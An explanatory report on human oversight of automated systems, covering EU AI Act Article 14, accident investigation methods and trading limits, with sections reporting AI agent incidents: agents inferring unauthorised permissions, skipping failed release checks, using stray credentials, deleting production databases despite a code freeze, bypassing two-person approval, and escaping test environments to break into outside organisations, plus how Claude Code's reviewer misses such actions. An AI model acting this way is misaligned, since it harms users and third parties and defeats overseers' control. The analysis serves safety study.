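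Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes many of the systems that employers use to screen job applicants. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The article also requires measures that help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

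The F/A-18 shootdown shows that an operator's understanding of a system matters as much as the power to stop it. The tactical director could have stopped the batteries, but he did not know what his order would do. An oversight rule like Article 14 would have given the Army a reason to make the batteries' mode obvious to him.

Article 14 does less to prevent routine approval, because people who are aware of automation bias can still be affected by it. It also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each independently caught 13.6% of mistakes, together they would catch only about 25%. Checking a face differs from checking a command, so the real figure could be much higher, but a provider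 would have to measure it to know.

Planting harmless test cases, as Anthropic's vendor did, is one way to check whether human approval has become a formality. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the number of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Occasional tests that the supervisor reveals afterwards should damage trust less, and they would also show whether reviewers get worse over a long shift.

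Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that already come under certain EU safety laws. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Article 14 will not govern weapons such as Patriot. Ordinary coding agents generally fall outside the high-risk categories.

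## AI agents that infer permissions they were not given

The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready did not realise that one of them would fire, but anyone who knew what mode the batteries were in could have predicted it. An AI agent's response to an instruction is much harder to predict. A user may ask it to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of a program's code) without saying which ones or whether it may delete them permanently, so the agent has to infer both.

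An AI agent has to infer some permissions, because a user who asks it to fix a bug will not list every file it may open. This becomes a problem when the agent infers permissions the user would not have approved.

Earlier automated systems did things that nobody wanted, but only within a fixed function. MCAS could move the stabilizer, and Knight's router could send orders. An agent that can type commands on a computer can do almost anything its user can do there, so a safety analysis cannot list all its possible actions. Wang and colleagues observe that earlier research on supervision concerned trained operators of fixed-function automation, whereas ordinary people now supervise agents and give them open-ended tasks in everyday language.

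### Patterns in Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives five examples adapted from it:

| Situation | What the agent did | What nobody had settled |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Issued a command to delete matching branches from the shared server | Whether the user meant only the copies on their own computer |
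| A user said "cancel my job" | Tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster | Which job the user meant, and who owned it |
| A login failed during a task | Searched the computer's settings for other credentials | Whether it could use credentials meant for other tasks |
| A check before a software release failed | Tried again with an option that skips the check | Whether the release was safe without it |
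| It wanted to share a script to get help with a fault | Prepared to post the script on an outside website | Whether the script was confidential |

Anthropic attributes most of this behavior to overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. It distinguishes overeagerness from honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as one set aside for testing, and from attacks in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page. Overeagerness and honest mistakes can be hard to tell apart. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong job has misidentified it, but has also assumed a close match was good enough.

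The agent skipped the failed check much as the Bayer operators bypassed an interlock that kept them from starting the process. The operators needed a supervisor's login to do this, but the agent needed only a different option in its command. Anthropic published examples from the log without counts, so the examples show what kinds of inference occur but not how often.

### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

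The automated check in Claude Code is an AI model that works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, then a slower stage reasons about whether to block it. Anthropic tested the check on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions, which the employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

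In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) does not clearly cover a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work on the shared copy of the code. The reviewer can make the same mistake when the user has previously approved a similar action.

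An automated reviewer can judge how dangerous a command is largely from the command itself. Judging whether the user consented to it is harder, because the reviewer has to know what the user meant by a few words, perhaps typed an hour earlier. A human reviewer other than the user would have some of the same difficulty.

More careful reasoning did not solve the problem. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions, but it stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower stage cut these false alarms to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it also released about five dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

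Anthropic also tried a version of the reviewer that saw the agent's commands but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. The reviewer needs the user's messages to recognise legitimate deletions, but seeing them can also lead it to approve deletions it should block.

The version of the reviewer in use sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve something. It also removes the results of commands, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job 123, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

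Consent is even harder to judge when one agent gives part of its work to another. The second agent receives the first one's instructions as if they came from a user, so a step that no person requested looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the check when the first agent hands over the task.

### Counting the public incidents

Wang and colleagues, whose collection includes the unrequested egg purchase, drew on two public databases containing 3,754 records of AI incidents. They found 979 records by searching by product name, tag and title, and removed 29 duplicates. They checked the other 950 against the original reports and kept 695. They rejected the remaining 255 because no agent was involved, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise between an agent and the people dealing with it.

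They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that qualified. If that sample is typical, the search missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three-quarters of the total. All 23 fit the existing categories.

Two of the researchers sorted a random sample of 200 incidents into groups, and the team revised the groups over more than 16 rounds until it had 12 categories. An incident could belong to more than one category. The same two researchers then classified 139 incidents separately to see whether they agreed. Their Cohen's kappa scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the categories, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

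Wang and colleagues coded an incident as high autonomy if the agent was making and acting on decisions itself, and as low autonomy if a person was involved in each thing it did. Three of the categories concern agents that moved beyond their task, permission or role:

| Category | Incidents | Of which high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 (35%) |
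| Overextended authority: a permission given for one purpose carries over to others | 44 | 28 (64%) |
| Behavioural drift: repeated use moves the agent away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 (23%) |
| All 695 incidents | 695 | 242 (35%) |

High-autonomy cases are as common among boundary violations as in the whole collection, but they make up nearly two-thirds of the cases of overextended authority. This is plausible, because an agent that works alone across many tasks has more chances to use access from earlier tasks in new ones. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences in reported incidents.

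"Drift" here means a change in the agent's behaviour, whereas Rasmussen used it for a change in people's practices. A Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give away stock, it bought a live fish, and the business went broke.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. Its fix was to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and the inherited access let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. A cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and denied that AI was the cause.

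### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 a company founder was using a coding agent from Replit under an explicit freeze on changes. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent nevertheless ran destructive commands on a live system and deleted the company's production database. Replit's chief executive called this unacceptable, and Replit began separating development and production databases.

The founder had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, so vague wording cannot explain this deletion. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, so the prohibition does not work like a real barrier. The agent later wrote that it had acted "without permission", but this is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a convincing explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true.

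In 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database and every backup of the storage volumes in about nine seconds. The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before release. It used an access token for Railway, which hosted the company's systems. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed destructive actions on the live system.

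MCAS took about nine seconds to move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, and a pilot could at least reverse that movement. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. The agent had high autonomy in 54 of them.

### Agents that left their test environments

Replit's and Cursor's agents damaged the data of customers who had chosen to use them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into organisations that were not involved in the agents' tasks.

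*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing an agent on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The agent escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability and, while looking for solutions to the benchmark, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

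OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse such requests, and relied on the test environment to contain it. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the agent "went rogue", because it was still pursuing its assigned goal. That seems right about the goal, but OpenAI had authorised hacking as part of a contained test, and the agent acted as if that permission extended to a company that had never agreed to take part.

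Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In another July test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a model acted against a real software project outside the test, though the institute reported no resulting harm.

European Commission officials first responded with general advice, saying on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used these powers within weeks of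 the incidents, to demand information from leading developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

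By early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or in January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

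The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A research exemption makes most sense when the research stays inside the laboratory, but these agents entered other organisations' systems, and the fact that they were still in testing did not make those organisations any safer.

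### Agents in industrial control

The incidents Wang and colleagues describe mainly involve software, so they provide little evidence about physical plants. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies warned that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such systems and advised operators to keep people involved.

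In the more established uses, the models do not control machinery directly. Siemens, for example, sells an assistant that drafts code for industrial controllers, and engineers can check the code before using it.

An agent can affect a machine without operating it directly. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an agent assigned to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could get the simulation to finish by loosening an error tolerance or removing a diagnostic, but either change might hide a real problem with the physics. Similarly, an agent asked to make a heated tank shut down less often could raise the interlock's temperature limit from 95°C to 105°C. The shutdowns might stop, but a faulty controller could then heat the tank 10 degrees further, although nobody had decided to allow that.

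### Is this ordinary software error?

Familiar engineering mistakes explain much of the damage. The PocketOS token allowed far more than managing domains, including destroying both the database and its backups. Replit's agent could reach a live database during development. Engineers have long advised giving each program only the access it needs, and a badly written script with the same access could have deleted the same data. Amazon gave a similar explanation for the Kiro outage.

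Excess access is more dangerous when an agent has it than when a fixed script does. Suppose a token allows 50 kinds of action and a script uses two of them. A reviewer can read the script and check those two. If an agent replaces the script, it may try any of the 50 when it meets an obstacle, so the reviewer has to consider them all. Access that was harmless for years can then become dangerous, as Knight Capital's old Power Peg code did when a reused flag switched it on.

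Tighter access limits also cannot settle every question of consent. An agent that cancels jobs for users needs permission to cancel them. An access rule could protect other people's jobs, but it could not identify which of the user's own jobs the user meant. Sometimes the user has no right to give consent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the member's place.

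A second AI model can judge what the user meant, but it may make mistakes in the same situations as the agent. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) gives a formula for how often errors get past both a system and its reviewer. If b is the chance that the system makes an error in a given situation and t is the chance that the reviewer misses it, the rate is the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is positive when the same situations tend to be hard for both.

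For example, suppose half of all requests are clear and half are vague. The agent oversteps on 1% of the clear requests, and the reviewer misses 5% of those errors. On the vague requests, the agent oversteps 9% of the time, and the reviewer misses 35% of the errors. Averaged across the two types of request, the agent's error rate is 5% and the reviewer's is 20%, so if their errors were unrelated, 1% of requests would lead to an overstep that nobody stopped. The actual figure is 1.6%, because the reviewer misses the most errors on vague requests, where the agent also oversteps most.

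Ghanem suggests testing for this by comparing how often a reviewer misses the first system's own errors with how often it misses planted ones. Claude Code's check missed 17% of the agent's real oversteps, compared with 11% of the dangerous commands planted in the experiment with professional testers. Ghanem would expect a difference in this direction, but the two tests used different kinds of commands and perhaps different versions of the check, and 52 real cases are too few to rule out chance.

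DeBardeleben largely agrees with the objection that regulators should simply hold companies responsible for their agents, since nobody holds an autopilot or a medical device accountable. But DeBardeleben argues that liability prevents harm only if it leads a company to take precautions, such as limiting what an agent can change and making its actions reviewable.

Treating these failures as ordinary software errors works well for the two deleted databases, because narrower access would have protected both. It works less well when an agent needs the access it misuses, as in several of Anthropic's examples. Designers then have to decide which inferences an agent may act on and which it must ask about. Claude Code's check treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to fix it.

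The wording of the agent's questions also affects how users respond. A user who sees "Allow this command?" for the fiftieth time will probably click yes, but "Cancel job 123, which belongs to a colleague?" gives them a clear reason to refuse.

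## How investigators establish what happened and who answers for it

After Replit's agent deleted a company's database, its explanation was weak evidence of what had gone wrong. People's accounts can also be unreliable, because their memories change once they know how an event ended. The best evidence that a system acted more independently than intended is therefore what people and machines recorded before anyone knew there would be an accident. Even when these records establish what happened, they do not settle who should answer for it.

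### Dating the gap

Investigators use specifications and safety analyses to establish how independently a system's designers meant it to act, certification records to establish what officials approved, and logs and interviews to establish what the system did in operation. They can then look for the date when any two of these stopped matching.

On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a stronger MCAS for the 737 MAX, while the certification papers still described the weaker one. The first crash happened two and a half years later. An investigator who started from the crash would mostly examine the pilots and the faulty sensor, whereas one who started from March 2016 would look at who approved the change and who never heard about it.

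The records often give only a range of dates for a change. Suppose the hospital pump's log shows that nurses took about 40 seconds to confirm a dose in January but only two seconds in June. Nobody can properly check a dose in two seconds, so the checking must have lapsed between those months. Interviews might narrow the range, for example if they reveal that the ward lost a nurse in April. They also fill gaps in the log, which shows that a nurse pressed the button but not whether she read the screen.

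### AcciMap and CAST

The simplest way to explain an accident is as a chain of events: the pump's sensor slips, the pump raises the dose, and the patient is injured. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, argues that models based on such chains account poorly for complex human decisions, software errors and organisational problems. This chain, for instance, doesn't explain why no nurse was nearby.

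Rasmussen and Inge Svedung developed a broader method called AcciMap, which works roughly as follows:

1. Write the harmful event near the bottom of a chart.
2. Divide the chart into six levels: government, regulators and industry bodies, company management, technical and operational management, the physical process and the actions of staff, and equipment and surroundings.
3. Work backwards from the event, placing each decision or condition that contributed to it on the right level.
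4. Draw arrows from causes to effects, including effects on other levels.
5. Identify the people on every level whose decisions could prevent a similar accident.

One line of arrows on the pump's chart might run from a hospital's budget to a night shift with a single nurse, and then to an unchecked dose. The method suits accidents like the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where separate decisions combined to cause the accident. But the arrows don't show whether a cause was essential or trivial, and two analysts can draw different charts of the same accident.

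Leveson's method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. Its five steps could be applied to the Patriot battery that shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003:

1. Define the loss, the hazard and the rule that should have prevented it. Here the rule was that no battery should fire unless a person had decided that it should.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what could give orders and what information came back. Commanders directed the battalion headquarters, which directed the batteries, which controlled the launchers.
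3. For each person and machine, record its responsibilities, what it did, and why. The tactical director ordered the launchers to ready because he thought this would only prepare them. His commanders had relied on keeping launchers on standby, so they had let the batteries stay in automatic mode.
4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole. The same order could either prepare a launcher or fire it, depending on a setting that the person giving the order might not know.
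5. Recommend changes and make someone responsible for checking that they work. The Army could, for example, require the director to confirm each battery's mode before giving the order.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, but a reprimand would leave the next director with the same ambiguous order. CAST's drawback is that it takes a lot of work. In *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, Wong (2021) finds that in-depth analyses of healthcare incidents often focus on blaming front-line staff. Wong considers CAST more effective, but says a lack of time and knowledge limits its use.

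### Macrae's analysis of the Uber crash

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, re-examined Uber's fatal crash in Tempe using 48 public documents: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven that Uber published and 23 press reports. Macrae labelled every relevant fact, combined the labels into 24 patterns of failure, and sorted the patterns into five categories:

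| Category | Source of the risk | Example from Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts of a system depend on one another | New software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests |
| Organisational | Roles, supervision and regulation | Nobody had the dedicated job of managing operational safety |
| Technological | What the machine can and cannot do | In the three weeks before the crash, people reportedly had to take over every one to three miles |
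| Epistemic | What people know about the system | Several serious near misses reportedly went unreviewed for days |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Staff who saw a danger could not halt testing |

The categories interact. In November 2017 Uber reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. A few days later it removed the software's emergency braking, saying this would avoid surprising other road users. Macrae's most practical conclusion is that a company should test only as much as it can learn from. An Uber manager had recommended something similar a few days before the crash: "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

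The frequent takeovers make it harder to argue that the operator became complacent because the car rarely failed. But the takeover rate is an average, and there may have been long stretches of the test route where little went wrong. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on a single crash and on partly contested press reports. It does not compare Uber with companies that tested similar cars and had no fatal crash, so it cannot show which of the 24 patterns made the accident more likely. The patterns also overlap, so they are not 24 separate causes. For example, Uber's decision to put one operator in each car instead of two appears in the organisational, epistemic and cultural categories.

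### What distorts an investigation

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* list hindsight bias, the search for a single root cause, and a focus on blame among the common traps. Hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a company's staff send 500 safety warnings a year, spread evenly over 100 subjects. After any accident, an investigator will find about five warnings on the right subject from the previous year. To judge whether managers were careless, the investigator also has to know how they handled the other 495.

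Missing records can leave investigators unable to answer a question. Alaska Airlines, for example, did not keep the wear measurements that might have revealed a trend before Flight 261 crashed. Macrae recommends that autonomous systems have event recorders like an aircraft's "black box", and that companies also record minor disruptions and near misses.

The company that made the system usually holds the logs, and it may be the only one that can interpret them. It can publish the evidence that suits it without saying anything false. Macrae reports that even inside Uber, some staff said they had been discouraged from seeking data about safety problems.

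An independent investigator can assemble evidence that no single company holds. The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, and for the Tempe crash it combined Uber's vehicle data with Volvo's simulations and records from the operator's phone. Uber could not have compelled Volvo or a phone company to help with an internal review. Courts can compel evidence too, but only for the case at hand, and a plea or settlement may end that case before the evidence is presented in public.

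A court may also have no reason to examine an accident's causes closely. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), an appeal ruling in the Boeing case, attributes both MAX crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS, although Indonesian investigators found nine contributing factors in the first crash alone. The judges were deciding what rights the victims' families had, so their ruling did not depend on the other factors.

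People may also speak more openly to investigators who are not trying to punish anyone. US law bars NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and Macrae wants similar protections for investigations of AI systems. But independent investigators can still miss things. Much of what Macrae reports about pressure inside Uber came from journalists, who obtained emails and interviewed staff about matters the NTSB had not explored.

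### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

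People blamed the nearest worker for accidents long before computers existed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* recounts an example from Leveson in which 170,000 American railway workers were disabled while coupling trains over seven years in the late nineteenth century. Managers blamed worker error, but the death rate fell when the government outlawed coupling by hand.

If Elish's argument held generally, we would expect legal penalties to fall mostly on operators. The Uber, Boeing and Knight cases show that this does not always happen, but they are too few to establish how often it does.

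Arizona prosecutors charged Uber's test operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable. This outcome fits Elish's argument well, since the NTSB had also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight.

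Although Boeing's public defence had relied on what pilots should have done, the Justice Department charged the company itself in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States (*United States v. The Boeing Company*). It agreed at the same time to defer the prosecution. The charge was that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS, so no court had to judge the decision to have MCAS rely on a single sensor. A jury acquitted one of the two, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, in a separate trial in 2022. Prosecutors did not charge the executives who had approved the redesign.

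In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the court rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested $1.1 billion. This included the maximum fine of $487.2 million, but the department counted $243.6 million that Boeing had paid earlier towards the fine. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant.

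Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge against Boeing on 6 November 2025, though he wrote that the government's deal with the company "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The Texas Lawbook reports that he called the government's concern about the risks of a trial "unserious", because Boeing had already signed a confession. But according to FlightGlobal, he concluded that he had no authority to refuse a dismissal just because he disagreed with it. The Justice Department defended the deal as the most just outcome available, citing the money it secured, including another $445 million for the families, or about $1.3 million for each person killed.

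The families appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights in reaching the 2025 deal, and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It also held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. In 2023 the same court had told the families that their challenge was premature. Their lawyer objected in The Volokh Conspiracy that the court was now treating it as too late (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, 2026). In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Boeing still faces civil trials over damages.

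The technician who missed one of eight servers was closest to the fault at Knight Capital, but the SEC's order penalised only the firm, which paid $12 million.

Legal duties explain these outcomes better than closeness to the accident does. The market access rule required Knight, as a broker, to have adequate controls. Boeing had a duty not to deceive the FAA. Arizona had no comparable safety rule for companies testing automated cars, but its ordinary criminal law applied to the person behind the wheel. Elish could fairly reply that a moral crumple zone forms when lawmakers leave the driver's duties in place while the company takes over most of the driving.

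### What control a person must have had

The opposing view is that supervising a machine is a job with real duties. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) distinguishes causing an outcome from deserving blame for it. An operator's role may include monitoring the system and stepping in when necessary. An operator who does this diligently can argue that an accident was not their fault, and by the same reasoning, one who neglects these duties may deserve blame.

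Uber's operator had accepted a duty to supervise the car. Macrae notes that operators received three weeks of training, which covered watching for pedestrians away from crossings, and that she had 152 hours of experience with the car driving itself. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. If nobody could hold operators responsible for such conduct, their promise to supervise would mean little.

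Whether blame is fair depends on how much control the person really had. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, describes four conditions for controlling a process safely, drawing on Leveson's work. A controller needs a goal, the ability to act, information about the state of the process, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Dobbe offers them as a guide to design, but they also work as a test of responsibility:

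| Condition | Uber's operator | Lion Air crew | Patriot tactical director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew what to prevent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could prevent it | Yes, by braking or steering | Yes, but under severe time pressure | Yes, by withholding the order or aborting the missile |
| Had the necessary information | Yes, by watching the road, though the car gave almost no warning | Only partly, amid false readings and several alarms | Only partly, because the system reported a missile that did not exist |
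| Understood how the system would behave | Broadly, because she knew it relied on her | Probably not, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual | No, because he thought the order would only prepare the launchers |

The Uber operator had much more of the control she needed than the other two did. It seems fair to hold her responsible for not watching the road, but she did not decide to disable Volvo's emergency braking or remove the second operator. Her guilt does not reduce Uber's responsibility for those decisions. The strongest part of Elish's argument is therefore that only the operator received a criminal penalty.

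The four conditions leave out whether a person could keep up the required attention. Uber's operators worked shifts of about eight hours and could drive for four and a half hours before they had to take a break. Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display for only half an hour. Streaming a television show is different from losing attention through tiredness, but other Uber operators had also broken the phone rule. Investigators can ask whether other trained people would probably have done the same in that job. If many would have, punishing one of them will do little to prevent the next accident, and the company that designed the job should also answer for what happened.

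## Limits that stop a system from outside

Designers can add a limit that stops the machine automatically, instead of relying on whoever is on duty. Financial regulators have written some of the most detailed rules on such limits, and two large trading errors show how well different kinds work.

### Outside, automatic and cumulative

An outside limit is a separate check between a system and the world. Like an interlock, it has to be independent of the system it restrains. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London brokerage describes what can happen otherwise. In January 2021 the brokerage decided to switch off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, the change also disabled the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. In May the router began generating about 600 orders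 a second for one stock. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert, because the alert depended on a disabled check. The exchange noticed the problem, and the router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time technicians stopped it.

A limit should also act without waiting for a person, who may need minutes to notice a problem and more time to find its cause. It should apply to the combined effect of a program's actions, because many actions that are each small enough to pass can together do enormous damage.

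### A cap on Knight's trading

Knight Capital's router made just over 4 million trades on 1 August 2012, averaging about 100 shares each. A limit on the size of a single order would not have stopped a typical one unless it was so strict that it also stopped much of Knight's ordinary business.

By the SEC's figures, Knight bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion short in 45 minutes, a total of $6.65 billion, or about $148 million a minute. If the positions grew steadily, an automatic cap of $200 million would have stopped the router after 81 seconds, when it had built up 3% of the final positions. The table also assumes that the $460 million loss grew in proportion to the positions.

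| Limit | Time until trading stops | Positions by then | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shares per order | No stop | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| Alert after 5 seconds, then a person takes 5 minutes to act | 5 minutes 5 seconds | $750 million | $52 million |
| Automatic cap of $200 million | 81 seconds | $200 million | $14 million |
| Knight's $2 million account limit, if connected to its orders | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |

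The actual saving from a cap might have been larger. Buying more of a stock tends to push up its price, so later purchases probably cost Knight more than earlier ones. If the loss grew with the square of the position, a $200 million cap would have limited the loss to about $400,000.

However, the cap has to measure the right quantity. If it had subtracted the value of the shares sold short from the value of the shares bought, the total would have been only $350 million by the end of the 45 minutes. A $200 million cap on that net figure would have taken almost 26 minutes to trigger, and Knight would have incurred 57% of the loss by then.

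Knight had never connected the $2 million limit to its orders, although one of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some strategies. Connecting this limit might have caused trouble, because the account temporarily held several types of position and could have reached $2 million for harmless reasons. A firm-wide cap would have tripped less often.

Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wants 500 shares, the router should never buy 600. This check doesn't require an estimate of how much the firm can afford to risk, and it would have caught the fault almost immediately. But it works only when someone has specified a total in advance, so a firm would still need a cap for other kinds of error.

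### What the rules require

The SEC's market access rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to brokers with direct access to US exchanges and similar trading systems. It requires controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset total. Brokers must also reject orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they appear to be duplicates.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets technical standards for algorithmic trading. It requires several kinds of control that act at different times. A separate regulation covers exchanges, which can pause trading for everyone.

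| Control | When it acts | What it checks | Whether it waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and size checks (US and EU) | Before an order reaches the market | Each order, or orders over a short period | No |
| Exposure limits (US and EU) | Before an order reaches the market | The total at risk for a customer or the firm | No |
| Repeat limit (EU) | After a set number of repetitions | How often a trading strategy has run | No, but a designated person must restart it |
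| Real-time alerts (EU) | Within five seconds of an event | Unexpected trading | Yes |
| Kill switch (EU) | When staff use it | Nothing; it cancels any or all unfilled orders | Yes |
| Exchange pause | When prices move too far | Prices, whoever is moving them | No |

A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. A faulty program can send new orders after a firm cancels its waiting ones, so RTS 6 also requires arrangements for shutting down the program. The firm must be able to tell which program, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Knight's staff could not quickly find the source of their unwanted positions.

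Both sets of rules also prevent people from changing the limits that apply to them. A US broker that lets customers trade through its connection must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control". RTS 6 similarly allows only the firm providing the connection to change the limits.

Having such a rule does not ensure that firms follow it. Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for more than a year when its router failed, and its compliance department had concluded that the firm met the requirements. The department had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Daniel Hawke, an SEC official quoted by Pfeifer, said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls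 every year. Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that it did not certify that the controls complied.

### Pausing the whole market

Exchanges can stop trouble that no single firm's limit would catch. In the 2010 Flash Crash, a five-second trading pause probably helped futures prices recover. US exchanges later adopted rules that pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. The exchanges also halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, except late in the day.

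In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have mechanisms for managing sharp price movements. The text reproduced by Better Regulation also requires them to limit how many orders each member can send per second. Exchanges must be able to suspend a member and cancel its unfilled orders, so a firm that has lost control of its own system has another way to stop it.

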